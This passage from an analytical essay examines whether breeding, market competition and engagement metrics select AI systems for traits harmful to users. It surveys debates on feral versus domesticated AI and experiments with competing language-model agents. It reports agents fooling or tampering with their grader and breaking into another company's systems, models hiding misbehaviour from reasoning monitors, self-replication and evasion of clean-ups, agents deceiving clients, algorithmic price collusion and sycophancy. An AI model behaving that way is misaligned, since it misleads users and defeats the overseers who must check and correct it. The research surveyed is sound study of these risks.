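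Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) objected that such an extreme conclusion needed the kind of formal model biologists and economists use. Researchers have since built several. Events since 2023 are harder to interpret. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry cites Will Rinehart's argument that the pressure to release new models has also led companies to build better alignment tools, and that models now score better on alignment tests. But Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 with about 1,200 agents. Much of their activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the computers of another company, Hugging Face.

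Better test scores could mean that models behave better or that they have become better at passing tests. The intrusion shows that agents can do serious harm while people are nominally in charge of them. But it happened during a single evaluation, so it doesn't show that selection among competing agents produced the behaviour.

### The comparison with domestic animals

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He uses Lewontin's minimal sense, which includes dog breeding, to show that natural selection applies to AI, but his claim that it makes creatures selfish relies on what happens when nobody chooses which ones reproduce. Many generations of selection in the minimal sense made cocker spaniels gentle.

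Boudry and Friederich use a graded scale from Godfrey-Smith's 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. It rates how Darwinian a process is on several dimensions, including how accurately individuals reproduce, whether small changes have small effects, and whether success depends on an individual's own features or on luck. Bacteria in a flask would score high on most of these. Most computer viruses score lower because they copy themselves without varying. Empires also score lower because they grow without clearly reproducing.

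AI development differs from the clearest biological cases in the source of new variants. When cells copy DNA, they make about one error per 100,000 letters, then repair almost all of these errors. The few that remain are small, undirected changes on which natural selection can act. In AI, it is unclear how much variation will come from copying errors and how much from deliberate redesign, which can change a great deal at once.

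AI systems also inherit from many sources, because companies borrow one another's ideas and publish models that anybody can build on. Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection weakens when innovations pass so freely between lineages. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will slowly build up complex instincts, as animals did. It is less reassuring about harm in general, because people also learn customs from many sources at once, and in the models of cultural evolution harmful customs still spread.

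Boudry and Friederich emphasize foresight most. Engineers partly understand how their systems work, so they can predict what a change will do. They also decide which versions to keep, and this matters more, because even if the variants arose at random, the result would depend on what the people choosing among them were looking for.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI with domestic animals. Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that test, dogs are domesticated, while house cats are at best partly domesticated, because most of them choose their own mates. Dog owners often kill aggressive dogs or keep them from breeding, which makes aggression a disadvantage. AI developers likewise decide which models to train and release. As Boudry and Friederich put it, GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Developers also try to weed out deceitful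 models.

A domesticated system isn't necessarily safe in their sense of the word, because its safety depends on what its breeders want. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

One objection is that an intelligent AI could work out what its breeders were looking for and hide its selfishness until after release. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already have to be selfish, so its deception can't explain how it became selfish. For selection to be the cause, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last without the developers noticing and responding, and they know of no convincing reason to expect that. They don't rule out other ways in which a deceptive AI could arise and cause a catastrophe.

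Competition between companies might still take away the breeders' freedom to choose. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became much safer while airlines competed. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode its standards.

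Both industries had strict regulation, and passengers have obvious reasons to avoid an airline whose planes crash. A product that gradually makes its users lonelier or less capable would give them much less warning. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences. AI has so many uses that regulators can't list all the ways it might fail, and its developers don't fully understand how it works. They compare the second difference with plant breeding before modern genetics, when growers selected for what they wanted but sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

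Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what could happen if AI systems began to reproduce without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. The systems would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Over many generations, they could evolve the drives that Hendrycks fears and resist anyone who tried to switch them off.

A highly intelligent AI outside human control might instead plan its own evolution. Selection still wouldn't be blind, but that is little comfort to people, because the AI would be designing its successors for its own purposes and people would no longer control the breeding.

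### The exchange in PNAS

In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the question in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS). According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they wrote about what they call evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment.

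Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved there without anyone designing them, and so did parasites of the parasites. The researchers kept the programs confined to their own computers.

They think some current methods are moving towards an ecosystem, and point to the Darwin Gödel Machine. It keeps an archive of programming agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests that version on programming problems. Boudry replies that people chose the problems, and that success on them largely determines which agents have offspring, so this is still breeding.

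The two sides also disagree about whether domestication is a safe comparison. Farmers have bred animals for milk or fur colour, which doesn't make them harder to control. Developers select AI for intelligence, which Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard as the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is true, but a chess program can only choose moves in a game, while an agent that can write software and use the internet has many more ways to escape control if something goes wrong.

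Another dispute is whether AI development still resembles breeding when there are many breeders. Anyone can copy and modify a downloadable model, so Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think its development looks more like ecology than husbandry. A company may select its models for obedience, but platforms that build on them may select for how much people use a product or for the ability to evade filters, and adversaries may select for offensive capability. Boudry points out that thousands of farmers with different tastes bred medieval crops, and says that many breeders with different aims are less likely to produce a single kind of AI, just as dog breeders have produced both terriers and poodles.

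This argument works if the breeders' aims differ. But companies with very different products may all want people to keep using their apps, and most would prefer a model that costs less to run. Selection could then push many products in the same direction without coordination.

Boudry published a shorter version of these arguments in PNAS as *Domesticated, not feral*. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because people can test complex systems only by watching what they do. Such tests may miss rare failures. Suppose a system causes a disaster once in a million tasks. A developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing no disaster. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will cause about 100 disasters a day.

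In a later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry responds that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. However, a flawed model could harm far more people than a dangerous dog, which can bite only those near it, because a developer can run the same model in millions of places at once.

Tests can also select for the wrong thing. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) modelled populations of beliefs, each with a score on an alignment test and a separate true value. Repeated selection on the scores could make deceptive beliefs take over.

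Boudry doubts that present models deceive anyone in the biological sense. When a moth's markings fool a bird, the genes for those markings leave more copies. Boudry thinks a language model is different because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools people. This seems too strong. If flattering answers bring a company more subscribers, the company has a reason to train its next model to flatter too, so flattery can spread even if the model doesn't want anything.

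Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They say that these abilities did not evolve but could allow an ecosystem to form.

If that happened, imperfect attempts at control could make the problem worse, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. Suppose a million copies of a program are loose, and 100 of them can evade a clean-up that destroys 99.9% of the others. Afterwards, about 1,000 ordinary copies and 100 evaders remain, so the evaders' share has risen from one in 10,000 to one in 11. A second clean-up, before any copies multiply, would leave about one ordinary copy and the 100 evaders.

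Boudry accepts that feral AI would be hard to eradicate, and expects a lasting contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. He adds that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is a reason to think humanity would survive, but not that people would be well. Malaria, for example, has never come close to wiping out humanity, but it makes many millions of people ill every year.

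Müller and colleagues think the possible damage is so great that governments should regulate evolvable AI before the danger is certain. Boudry objects that this kind of precaution does harm too, and blames it for delaying nuclear power and rice enriched with vitamin A. In practice, though, the two sides are close. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want people to keep complete, centralised control of AI reproduction, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves.

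Rana and Singh, who joined the exchange in July 2026, think regulators need a way to tell when a system has come close to an ecosystem. They propose checking five things:

1. whether the system can create new copies or instances of itself;
2. whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next;
3. whether anything alters them, such as retraining, merging or self-modification;
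4. whether rewards, test scores, engagement, sales or survival favour some versions over others;
5. whether it can act on the outside world, for example through browsers, cloud services or robots.

Rana and Singh would require developers to record the ancestry of powerful agents and to be able to revoke each variant. They would also bar agents from acquiring cloud computers on their own or deploying themselves without supervision. Most of these rules would be fairly easy to check. But they are mainly meant to keep people in control of reproduction, and a developer could comply with all of them while revising an ordinary chatbot to increase engagement.

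### What formal models add

Harris's theory of self-designing AI, discussed earlier, falls between breeding and the wild, because people control selection without controlling variation.

Harris proves that fitness need not rise in such a population. A program may design a less successful successor, which designs a worse one still. Long-run success depends on a program's "lineage exponent", which measures the growth of its whole line of descendants. Suppose one lineage alternates between tripling and staying the same size, while another grows by a factor of 1.8 every generation. The first has a higher average growth factor, 2, but after ten generations it has multiplied by 243 and the second by 357.

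If fitness has a limit and programs have some chance of being copied unchanged, fitness converges on its highest reachable level. The effect on people depends on how closely fitness matches what is useful to them. If there is also a limit to how harmful a program can be, usefulness settles at whatever level goes with the highest fitness. Without a limit on harm, catastrophes can still happen. For example, if the share of harmful programs halved every generation but the harm done by each one tripled, total harm would grow by half each generation.

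Harris's model leaves out communication between programs and any change in their strategy in response to people. Lo and Zhao's model includes human responses, and it suggests that punishing bad behaviour more severely can backfire. Genuine compliance wins only if penalties are strong enough to deter misbehaviour but not so strong that evasion becomes more advantageous than compliance.

This can happen if inspectors sometimes punish honest systems by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compliant system earns 8 and inspectors wrongly punish it 10% of the time. A misbehaving system earns 10 and they catch it 90% of the time. One that evades inspection earns 6, after the cost of evasion, and they never catch it. If the penalty is P, the average earnings are:

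- compliance: 8 − 0.1P
- open misbehaviour: 10 − 0.9P
- evasion: 6

Compliance has the highest payoff when the penalty P is between 2.5 and 20. Open misbehaviour does best with a smaller penalty, and evasion with a larger one. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment with a similar outcome. Researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning, and under strong pressure the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping. Lo and Zhao also find that good behaviour established through control can gradually disappear once the restrictions end, unless people's responses continue to favour it.

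These models show that human control over reproduction is not enough to guarantee a good result, because breeders also need to recognise the traits they want. The models don't establish how likely their outcomes are, since the results depend on assumptions about what gets computing power or escapes detection.

### Breeding for revenue

Selection here includes breeding, so premise 3, that AI systems are under selection, is true on either side's account. The two sides disagree mainly about how soon AI might reproduce without supervision and whether it would then become selfish.

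We can ask whether selection lowers wellbeing without first answering either question. In *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, Ramsey and Tao (2026) reject the emphasis on selfishness altogether. That seems right, at least for wellbeing. Wheat and chain letters are not selfish in any interesting sense, and a chatbot doesn't have to be selfish to spread and leave its users worse off.

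The comparison with dogs can also mislead, because someone who breeds a dog to keep has to live with it, while an AI company breeds products for other people to live with. Darwin wrote that "Man selects only for his own good", and what is good for a company may be revenue or engagement. Boudry himself cites tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible, to show that such harms come from human intentions and not from blind evolution. That is a fair point about the cause, but intentional design did not make cigarettes less harmful.

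Boudry also says that pressure from companies, regulators and consumers has made AI obedient and helpful, to the point of being annoyingly sycophantic. So breeding has apparently produced at least one trait that many users would be better off without. Whether breeding makes products worse overall depends on how closely the traits breeders select for match those that improve wellbeing.

Suppose a company makes 100 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest engagement. If engagement follows a normal distribution, the winner will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, a standard deviation being a measure of how much the versions typically differ. If engagement and users' wellbeing have a correlation of ρ, and the relation is linear, the expected change in wellbeing is:

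2.5 × ρ standard deviations

Wellbeing falls by half a standard deviation if the correlation is −0.2 and rises by the same amount if it is +0.2. The company does the same thing in both cases, and can't tell them apart unless it also measures how its users are doing.

The correlation can also change once the company starts to select on engagement. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, discusses Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when people make it a target. Teachers who have to raise test scores, for example, may neglect whatever isn't tested. People might at first spend more time with a chatbot because it helps them, so engagement would be a reasonable sign of benefit. After several rounds of selection, the developer may have used up the easy ways of making the chatbot more helpful, and the next version selected may be the one people find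 hardest to stop using.

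## Experiments with competing language models

To find out which traits go together with success, researchers can have language models compete in small artificial markets, which they can rerun, unlike real ones. They can then measure both the trait that earns money and traits that don't.

### A trait without a price

Charlie Pilgrim and colleagues published one such experiment, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, in October 2026. Each run lasted 25 rounds and began with 20 agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents answered problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). They differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt, and a new agent replaced it, using an altered copy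 of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors.

One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another had no fine for errors but charged one unit for each token of output (a word or part of a word). In a neutral condition without money, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Founders with descendants at the end |
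|---|---|---|---|
| Errors fined | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 | 5.1 of 20 |
| Tokens charged | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 | 1.3 of 20 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 | 6.7 of 20 |

The rules of the token market did not penalise accuracy, but they did penalise token use, and more accurate agents tended to use more tokens. An agent that used 309 tokens per problem lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt after five rounds, while one that used 160 lasted for 17. Across all 1,751 agents, token use and accuracy had a correlation of 0.82, and it was nearly as strong within each condition. The researchers had switched off the feature that lets this model reason at length before it answers, so it could do long multiplication reliably only by writing out the steps, which used more tokens. Prompts that suppressed these steps, with lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", became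 more common, and accuracy fell as they spread. In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the last round descended from a single founder.

The agents could not have been saving tokens in order to survive. Nobody told them how the market paid or that they could go bankrupt. They got no feedback on their answers and had no memory between rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts was not given the payment rule either. The population changed only because some prompts avoided bankruptcy long enough to be copied. Incentives can therefore shift an unrewarded trait without any agent intending it, and training these agents not to scheme would have made no difference.

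Accuracy also rose in the neutral condition, where nothing favoured accurate agents, but the rise was not statistically significant after correction for the 12 tests that Pilgrim and colleagues ran (p = 0.117). It may still be real, if the rewriting tended to produce more careful prompts. In the terms of the Price equation, that would be a transmission effect. It could account for part of the improvement in the market that fined errors, although accuracy there ended significantly above the neutral level. It can't explain the result in the token market, where accuracy fell.

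The researchers chose arithmetic because they already knew that tokens and accuracy go together, and they adjusted some of the settings after a pilot. The result is therefore a demonstration, and gives no idea how common such side effects are. Their token market also has remarkably careless buyers, who go on paying for answers that are wrong nine times out of ten. Suppose buyers also deducted a fine F for each wrong answer. With the final averages from the two markets, the earnings per round would be:

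- careful agents: 100 − 443 − 0.06F
- terse agents: 100 − 160 − 0.90F

Careful agents do better once the fine for an error, F, exceeds about 337, which is more than three times the payment for an answer. If buyers checked only one answer in ten, they would have to fine each error they found ten times as much. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest a follow-up experiment with markets that price both traits.

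### Winning over an audience

In other experiments the buyers care about quality but can judge it only from what the seller writes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements for election candidates, and social media posts about news stories. For each item a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message and, in one version of the method, on the audience's reasons as well. This training selected only for popularity, although El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

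A larger model, GPT-4o, compared messages about new items with the source material and flagged any false or harmful messages. The table shows the results of training that included the audience's reasons. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of contests against its untrained version.

| Setting and model | Gain in win rate | Share of messages flagged, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
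| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation 5.7% → 7.2%; populism 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation 5.1% → 6.4%; populism 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation 1.7% → 4.8%; encouraging harmful behaviour 1.6% → 1.9% |
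| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation 7.8% → 5.5%; encouraging harmful behaviour 1.0% → 1.4% |

Nine of the ten rates rose. El and Zou's abstract gives more dramatic figures. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The social media figures are the only set that comes from a single trained model. The training that produced the 6.3% sales gain raised misrepresentation by 5.7%. In elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama, but the rise in harmful content comes from Qwen.

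Percentage increases can also exaggerate changes in rare events. Each test used 1,024 items, so the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing means about 27 misleading pitches instead of 23, a difference that could easily be chance. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation, from about 17 posts to 49, is much less likely to be chance. In one example, a trained model raised the death toll of a bombing from the reported 78 to 80.

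The side effects also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. Populism and misrepresentation rose again, but on average election disinformation did not change and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. With the original audience, Llama's social media posts became more popular and less false. Falsehood may have helped to win over the audience in some settings and merely accompanied a popular style of writing in others, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

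Lying has a more obvious use in bidding for a contract. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents compete for a client in 50 scenarios. The agents had private profiles of their real abilities, and the client saw only what they wrote. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions. When the instructions did not mention deception, agents based on six models won 2% to 10% of contracts before this revision and 20% to 48% after it. GPT-5 went from 6% to 48%.

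Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerged as an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Their experiment doesn't test this, because it had no population in which honest and deceptive agents could replace each other, and each agent revised its instructions only once. Deception was also common from the start, with agents making at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before the revision and in 90% to 98% after it. The share of GPT-5's turns that contained a false claim rose from 64% to 78%. Its win rate rose much more, so the agents had probably become more persuasive in other ways too.

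Agents could also win after being instructed to favour honesty, and Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contract this way. It made false claims in a smaller share of its turns (about 40%) than agents without such guidance, but made more false claims per session, so its success is weak evidence that honesty wins contracts. Ying and colleagues report that deceptive strategies worked better in unfamiliar scenarios. Qwen won all of these with a strategy it had developed under instructions to deceive, and 67% with one developed under instructions to be honest. But they tested only nine such scenarios, and none of the clients could ask for references or refuse to hire a dishonest firm again.

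### Cooperation and average payoffs

Competition can also lead to better behaviour. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives away some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. Everyone ends up richer if everyone gives, but each agent does better in the short run by keeping what it has. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. Over ten generations, cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined slightly in all five with GPT-4o. The first generation gave away at least half of its resources on average in those three Claude runs, and slightly less than half in the other two.

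These agents knew the rules and that the best performers would survive, so they could plan, unlike the agents in the arithmetic market. Vallinder and Hughes also had no neutral condition. In the best run of each model, new Claude agents often gave more than the survivors they had learned from, while new GPT-4o agents often gave less. The rewriting of strategies, and not only selection, may therefore have changed behaviour.

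*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested four newer models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players do best together by cooperating but each can gain by cheating. The models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies, which then multiplied according to their payoffs. When the three types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type took over more often than either of the others in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative model, although the company's earlier GPT-4o had done worst in Vallinder and Hughes's game.

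The outcome depended heavily on the starting conditions. Zúñiga Bolívar also ran populations in which two-thirds of the agents started out aggressive and one move in ten went wrong by accident. Aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of these runs, depending on the model and prompt. Without selection they would have taken over in about 67%, so selection did little to help cooperation.

Two players who meet repeatedly can respond to cheating by cheating in return, but this is harder in a large group. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who let AI assistants play for them and tended to copy the set-ups of more successful users. Each set-up combined a model with an instruction to be selfish or public-spirited. In one game, players could keep a unit of money or pay it into a common fund, which was doubled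 and divided equally among everyone. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four, but only about 0.03 of it in a group of 64.

The table gives the total payoff after 2,000 generations on a scale from the worst possible result (0%) to the best (100%).

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing to prevent a disaster | 57% | 23% |
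| Harvesting a shared resource that regrows | 91% | 15% |

In the common fund game with groups of 64, 89% of users ended up with selfish set-ups. Users mostly copied people who were doing better, yet the average player ended up with about one unit per round when everyone could have had two. Small groups did better in this game and in the harvesting game, probably because some happened to consist entirely of cooperators, who earned enough for others to copy them.

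This is the closest of these experiments to selection for spread over wellbeing, because the set-ups that spread lowered the users' own average payoff. But the payoffs are points in a game, and none of the experiments measures wellbeing. Willis and colleagues also assume that users can't negotiate, build a reputation or stay loyal to a product, all of which might protect cooperation in practice.

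More cooperation among AI agents isn't always good for people either. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, found that automatically improving pricing agents' prompts led the agents to stable tacit collusion, in which sellers coordinate their prices without an explicit agreement. Customers can end up paying more as a result.

### Buyers who can check quality

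El and Zou found that human raters preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56% of comparisons, but they note that real users also have outside knowledge and can penalise fabrication. Real customers can also test a product, complain or buy from somebody else.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, built a marketplace in which AI merchants write product listings and the platform learns about the products only from buyers' complaints. Under competitive pressure, merchants with a standard instruction to be honest still fabricated 63% to 80% of the claims they added, counting a claim as fabricated if the product records did not support it.

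The platform then lowered a merchant's star rating, which reduced its sales, when complaints rose above the level expected from mistakes. This penalty alone barely changed what merchants wrote, though it could still protect buyers because dishonest merchants sold less. To change the merchants' behavior, Yang and colleagues reminded them, when their rating fell, to reconsider whatever might have reduced their sales. When merchants also kept a memory of this lesson, fabrication fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in the two models that had fabricated most.

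Other systems reward honesty or useful work in different ways. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a model trained to spot fraudulent sellers, which continued to detect them even when most sellers were fraudulent. In *Economy of Minds* (2026), agents accumulate wealth when their work contributes to a rewarded result, and wealthier agents are more likely to leave descendants. Selection therefore favours useful work, provided the rewards go to results that are actually good.

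*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) makes a theoretical case that a user can get the full benefit of a perfectly aligned AI by consulting several that are misaligned in different ways. This requires the market as a whole to be roughly aligned with the user. If every provider profits from the same exaggeration, consulting more of them will not help much.

Complaints protect buyers only if enough misled buyers notice they were misled. Buyers soon find out that a "waterproof" bag leaks, but they may never learn that their "organic" soap isn't organic. Suppose 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the platform ignores complaint rates of up to 7.5% to be fair to honest sellers. If 30% of misled buyers complain, a merchant can mislead one buyer in ten without penalty. If 10% complain, the merchant can mislead half of all buyers, and if only 7.5% do, it can mislead everyone.

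## Whether users choose the AI that is good for them

Products that serve their buyers usually take market share from products that don't. If a translation program makes embarrassing mistakes, its users suffer for them and switch to a better program. This happens only when buyers know what serves them and bear the consequences of their choice. The correlation between a product's spread and its users' wellbeing is then positive, and selection raises average wellbeing even if every company cares only about revenue.

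The correlation can be weak or negative under four conditions:

1. Hidden quality: users can't tell whether the product is good for them.
2. Short-term preferences: users choose what pleases them today over what they would want in the long run.
3. Harm to third parties: someone other than the user bears the cost.
4. Collective traps: people use a product because others do, although they would prefer that nobody did.

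### Advice that flatters

People who ask for advice often hope for agreement, but an adviser helps them most by pointing out what they have missed. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with them in 51% of cases. The tests date from 2025, so current models may do better or worse.

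Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with GPT-4o. One version of the model was instructed to treat the user's actions as justified, and the other to treat them as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving version rated themselves about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the quality of its answers 9% higher and their likelihood of using it again 13% higher.

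This comparison probably exaggerates how much people like flattery, because the alternative was a model that disapproved of whatever they had done, and few people would return to such an adviser. It is also unclear whether the approving model misled its users, since nobody knew who had been at fault in these quarrels. In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in quarrels where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and flattery had similar but larger effects on their judgement.

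Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, added the missing neutral version. They gave 500 people short conversations with unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging models. The sycophantic model was the one that 54.6% most wanted to continue with, compared with a third expected by chance. These people tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

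In a separate trial with 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned participants to one of the three models or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Users of the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with real-life social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral version. The two groups did not differ in mood or in how much time they spent with other people.

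These results allow a rough estimate of the selection term in the Price equation. If the three models begin with equal numbers of users and the sycophantic one then grows to 54.6%, users' average satisfaction with their social lives falls by 0.213 × 0.19, or about 0.04 points on the seven-point scale. This assumes that users of the challenging model are as satisfied as users of the neutral one. The estimate may be too high for everyday use, because the researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could do harm, but three weeks may also be too short for the full effect to appear.

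Ibrahim and colleagues also tested 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict. People who talked to the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who talked to the neutral model. So some of the effect that Cheng and colleagues measured may have come from the disapproving model prompting people to reconsider.

Users who don't recognise flattery can't correct for it and have no reason to switch to another chatbot. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. PsyPost reports other experiments in which people tended to regard sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. But people do not accept everything a chatbot writes. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted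 moral advice that came with poor justifications.

A chatbot's approval can also harm the other person in the quarrel, who has no say in which chatbot the user chooses. When participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments wrote to that person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

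In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how users' reactions influenced both the model's training and the decision to release it.

OpenAI combines several reward signals in reinforcement learning, and for this update it added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

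Before the release, OpenAI let a small number of users try the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time, and decided to trust the users' response over the testers' doubts.

The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the model encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. The company promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over such behaviour even if users in trials liked the model.

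Selection by user ratings had favoured a trait that OpenAI's guidelines discouraged. El and Zou found something similar when they trained models to please simulated audiences. But OpenAI showed that a developer who notices an unwanted trait can remove it quickly, as Boudry's comparison with domestic animals would suggest.

The company noticed because the change was sudden and extreme. It might have missed a slow drift towards flattery, and the model already flattered users to some extent before the update. For their experiments with imagined quarrels, Cheng and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, which took the user's side in all four cases even though people on Reddit had judged the user to be in the wrong.

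### Companions people miss but like less

People's liking for a product can fade while their desire for it grows. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by adjusting the internal workings of one model, Llama 3.1 70B. At one extreme the model joked, expressed emotions and tried to befriend the user, and at the other it was cold and formal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with different versions for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks.

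In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people came to like the cold versions more. Yet users of the warm versions were sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also expressed more interest in future AI companionship. They did not find the warm versions more helpful, and their emotional and social health ended up no better or worse.

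By the end of the experiment, 23% of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less, which is an early sign of dependence but not a diagnosis of addiction. About one more person in every 23 showed this pattern when using a warm version instead of a cold one, and one more in every 11 when they also discussed emotional topics.

Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, and those reactions would overstate how much users will like a warm model later. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that they had become warmer by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Selection for immediate appeal could explain this, although more capable models may also be better at friendly conversation. The average 2025 model was still a little less warm than the version users found most appealing, so developers could gain by making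 models slightly warmer. Users found warmth beyond that level off-putting.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports more mixed results from a four-week trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. It randomly assigned each person a mode (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

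People who talked to ChatGPT for longer were lonelier at the end of the study, spent less time with others and depended on the chatbot more, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, so lonely people may have talked more. The research questions in OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), concern voice and topic, which the researchers assigned at random.

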